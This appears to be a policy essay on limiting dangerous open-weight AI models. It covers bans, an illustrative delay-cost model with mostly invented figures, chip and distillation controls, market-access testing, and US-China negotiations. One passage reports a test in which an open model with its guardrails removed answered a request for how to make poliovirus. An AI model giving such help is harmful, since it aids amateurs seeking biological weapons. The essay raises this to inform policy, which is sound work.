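Mark MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail a safety review. The ban would cover the companies that distribute or run the weights as well as the businesses that use them. Amodei's argument doesn't refute this proposal, because criminals would also lose access to a model through any host that stopped offering it.

MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy replies that people make the same argument against gun control, yet many countries have banned guns and become safer. Governments also ban child pornography and copyright infringement, knowing that some people will break the law. A person who wants a banned model would have to find the weights on a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such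 as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would push the model into the underground markets that sell stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies don't use.

The comparison with guns is weak because police can seize a gun, and its owner can't copy it for free. Copyright is a closer comparison, since enforcement has never removed pirated films from the internet, but it has made them less convenient, and most people now pay for a legal service. MacCarthy also exaggerates in saying that anyone misusing a model would have to go through American companies. Alibaba runs its own large model library, ModelScope, and a criminal group can buy its own servers.

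Some of the most worrying users may still be easy to deter. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit organisation, who told a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, though not necessarily correctly, and asking took no technical skill. Somebody who needs that much help with biology may also need help to find a banned model and set up the machines to run it. A foreign intelligence service would not need that help. A ban is therefore likely to hinder amateurs more than professionals. This makes it more useful against biological weapons, where the main fear is that AI will make amateurs capable, than against hacking, where professionals already do much of the damage.

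### An illustrative model of delay

If foreign developers will eventually publish a comparable model, an American order can only gain time. The example below is an estimate of when gaining time does more good than harm. The lags of four and seven months are AISI's estimates for hacking, and all the other figures are invented.

Suppose that an American developer at the frontier plans to publish a model that is very good at hacking, and that the government orders it to offer only an online service until a foreign developer publishes an equivalent. The net gain from the order, for a lag of at least three months, is

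net gain = m × (s × H − B) + (m − 3) × g × H × 12

The symbols have these meanings and values:

- m is the number of months until the foreign model appears.
- H is the harm that public weights would cause each month, here $500 million.
- s is the share of that harm that the order prevents while it lasts, here 80%. The rest comes from attackers who steal a copy or manage with another tool.
- B is the benefit that users lose each month because they have only the online service, here $500 million.
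- g is the share by which each useful month of preparation lowers the harm over the following 12 months, here 4%. Preparation takes three months to have any effect, because defenders must find the flaws and software makers must repair them.

The value of g should include only repairs that defenders would not have made by the same date if the weights had been public. Publishing the weights also gives defenders the model and a strong reason to hurry, so g could be much lower than officials expect.

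| | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented during the delay | $1.60 billion | $2.80 billion |
| Later harm prevented by better defences | $0.24 billion | $0.96 billion |
| Benefits lost | $2.00 billion | $3.50 billion |
| Net gain | −$0.16 billion | +$0.26 billion |

With these figures, the order does slightly more harm than good if the lag is four months. The harm and good balance at a little over five months, and at seven the order does slightly more good than harm because the preparation has had time to take effect.

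If nobody uses the delay to repair anything, the order loses $0.4 billion with the shorter lag and $0.7 billion with the longer one. If somebody leaks the weights early and the order prevents only 40% of the harm, the losses are $0.96 billion and $1.14 billion. In both cases waiting longer makes things worse, so officials should lift the order. But if public weights would do $1 billion of harm a month, twice the original figure, even a four-month delay gains about $1.7 billion. The case for delay is even stronger for the dangerous virus model in the earlier calculation, where the monthly harm was two and a half times the benefits lost.

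The objection about foreign developers holds fully when an equivalent model is already public. An order against Ergo over hacking risks would probably have gained no time, because Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro some weeks earlier. The lag of four to seven months matters only when a developer is about to publish a model as capable as the best closed ones.

A rule that applied to every new generation of models would also delay attackers by a few months each time. They would always have the older open model while defenders worked with the newer closed one. That steady advantage could be worth more than any single delay, provided defenders used the time to make repairs.

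### Limits on chips and distillation

One way to affect developers outside American law is to make dangerous models slower and more expensive for them to train. In the example, lengthening the lag from four months to seven turned a loss into a gain. Amodei proposes that the United States refuse to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and stop the smuggling that gets around existing limits. He argues that without American chips, China can't train more powerful models than the United States because it makes too few chips of its own.

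The United States tightened its limits in November 2026 with the rule on chips and remote data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Bessent as saying that the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Chinese companies had ordered few, which Bessent attributed to China's effort to develop its own chips, though he thought those were probably many years behind. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Beijing had discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, although it was better than the Chinese chips they could get. If Beijing is discouraging these purchases, a stricter American limit on the H200 would change little in the short run.

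American chip limits could make Chinese models somewhat weaker, but they could also give developers another reason to publish the weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a Chinese start-up with few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. Publishing the weights lets customers run the model on their own machines.

Distillation lets a developer partly make up for a shortage of chips, because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei says distillation cannot make Chinese models equal to American ones but can bring them within a few months of the American models. If that is right, developers of closed models could lengthen the lag by detecting customers who collect answers on an industrial scale and closing their accounts. The government could also penalize the companies behind those accounts.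 Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his office regards Chinese distillation as intellectual-property theft.

But a broad rule would also catch much ordinary work. The industry letter defends distillation as a common way to improve and test models, and asks policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Anthropic agrees that the remedy should be targeted. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions even on independently built models. A regulator with only the finished weights would struggle to prove the difference, because one model's answers can resemble another's for innocent reasons. Records of the accounts and payments used to collect a closed model's answers would be better evidence, and the closed developers hold them.

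Simon Hedlin suggests that closed developers sell distillation rights to American companies that make open models, which Hedlin hopes would help those companies compete with Chinese developers. The sales would not slow foreign developers, and they could shorten the lag between closed models and American open ones. To avoid speeding the release of dangerous open models, the contracts would have to exclude dangerous abilities or require safety tests before publication.

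### Conditions on access to the American market

MacCarthy thinks that requiring safety tests before a model enters the American market would strengthen the American position in talks with China, and that the August exemption for open models gave up that leverage.

The condition would affect a developer mainly through its revenue from American customers. Moonshot and Z.ai sell online access as well as publishing weights, and Alibaba has a cloud business that benefits when people build on Qwen. They would lose sales if American cloud companies couldn't offer their models and American businesses couldn't use them. A developer that publishes mainly for prestige, or because its government wants it to, would have less reason to comply. Any developer could still publish its weights as soon as it decided that the American market wasn't worth the wait.

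Officials could enforce a simple review rule without the developer's help. American hosts would have to wait to offer a new frontier model until CAISI had downloaded and tested the weights, and would have to drop the model if it failed. With GLM-5.2, American users would have waited about three weeks. People abroad could still get the model, but the rule would give the developer a reason to submit its next one before publication, when a bad result could still affect the release.

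Such a condition would be hard to defend if it applied only to Chinese models, because an American developer could then publish an equally dangerous model without any test. The rule should therefore also apply to Ergo and Muse Spark Open, once such models reach the threshold. Developers would be more likely to comply if other large markets adopted the rule too. The European Commission can already ask a foreign developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, and few companies would willingly give up both Europe and the United States.

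### China's own rules on open release

China has more control over its developers' open releases than the United States has over those of American developers. Every AI service for the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the country's internet regulator. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop a company from publishing weights, by law or other means. It follows that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

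Webster gives several reasons why Chinese officials tolerate open models. The models have brought Chinese companies attention, investment and goodwill abroad, and they undercut the high prices of American ones. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents will use them against the Communist Party, because anyone who tried to reach a large Chinese audience would still face identity checks and surveillance. A growing cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness, security and control in a single list of principles for AI. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

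The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials were already talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that month about restricting foreign access. On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register before exporting any of them, according to the commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November, and no final version had been found by early December.

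Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, describes details of China's draft export controls from a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster. The draft's thresholds for large models are more than 10^26 training operations, more than two trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's top ten. It would ban exports of models trained on what China classifies as "core data", but would not cover online access to a restricted model. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, by contrast, restricted online access.

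The draft is lenient on open release. In the Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a ministry spokesperson said that companies publishing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, in most cases as soon as they apply. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and the spokesperson warned that this technology could threaten China and everyone else if non-state groups obtained it. It is unclear how the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that can also write such code.

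According to the account Stan cites, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed the registration within a week and obtained the right to publish their models and license them abroad. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off open releases, but is not doing so now. The registration rule was in force in November, but it did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. Officials must have approved the release, considered it outside the rule or failed to enforce the rule.

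Even a light licensing system gives Beijing a way to intervene. Beijing could replace automatic approval with a real safety test by changing its own policy, without waiting for a legislature or worrying much about a free-speech lawsuit. The United States would need to persuade Beijing to use this existing power.

### Agreement with China and other states

The United States and China began setting up a way to discuss such questions at a summit in Washington in late September 2026. They agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (Naharnet, 2026) notes that both sides confirmed the channel but describes the summit as short on breakthroughs.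 Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be the most relevant part of their cooperation for open weights, since published weights can't be recalled after a warning. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

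Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. He mentioned no agreement on open-weight models, and he described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Another meeting was due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The autumn's talks had produced a channel, a dialogue and a promise about military AI, but no known limit on what either country's developers may publish.

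A narrow agreement on biological weapons looks more achievable than a general one. A pandemic would hurt China as much as the United States, so Amodei thinks Beijing might accept limited cooperation, including tests of the most capable models in both countries. MacCarthy also recommends keeping joint work narrow and technical. The two countries already help each other against child pornography networks and online scams, despite disagreeing about much else. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach, because both governments' intelligence services want to be good at it.

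Hedlin argues that the United States would bargain better if it had frontier open models of its own, because both sides would then give up something similar. Without such models, an American proposal to restrict open weights could look like an attempt to cripple China's AI industry. Hedlin also wants the United States to share methods for making open models safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The plan's weakness is that American developers would first have to publish more capable open models, which is the danger the agreement is meant to control. Ergo and its successors may be enough for bargaining without a special effort to reach the frontier.

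An agreement might begin with each government promising to have open models above a certain level retrained and tested for biological dangers before release, and to hold back any model that gives an amateur substantial help. Each government could check the other's published models, since anyone can download and test them. That makes cheating easier to detect than under many arms-control treaties, where inspectors need permission to enter a site. But the check comes after publication, so a single breach could do permanent damage. The governments would also need to exchange some test results before release, but neither would want to reveal its most sensitive tests.

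An agreement between the United States and China could be useful even if other countries joined only later. Hedlin cites a count in which the United States produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, China 35, and France and Britain one each. The two governments could therefore cover most of the developers likely to reach a dangerous ability first. Developers elsewhere would catch up in time, especially as training gets cheaper. France would matter early because of Mistral, though the EU's AI Act already covers Mistral's releases. Developers in Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates mostly adapt models that others have published, so withholding the original weights would also limit what they could release.
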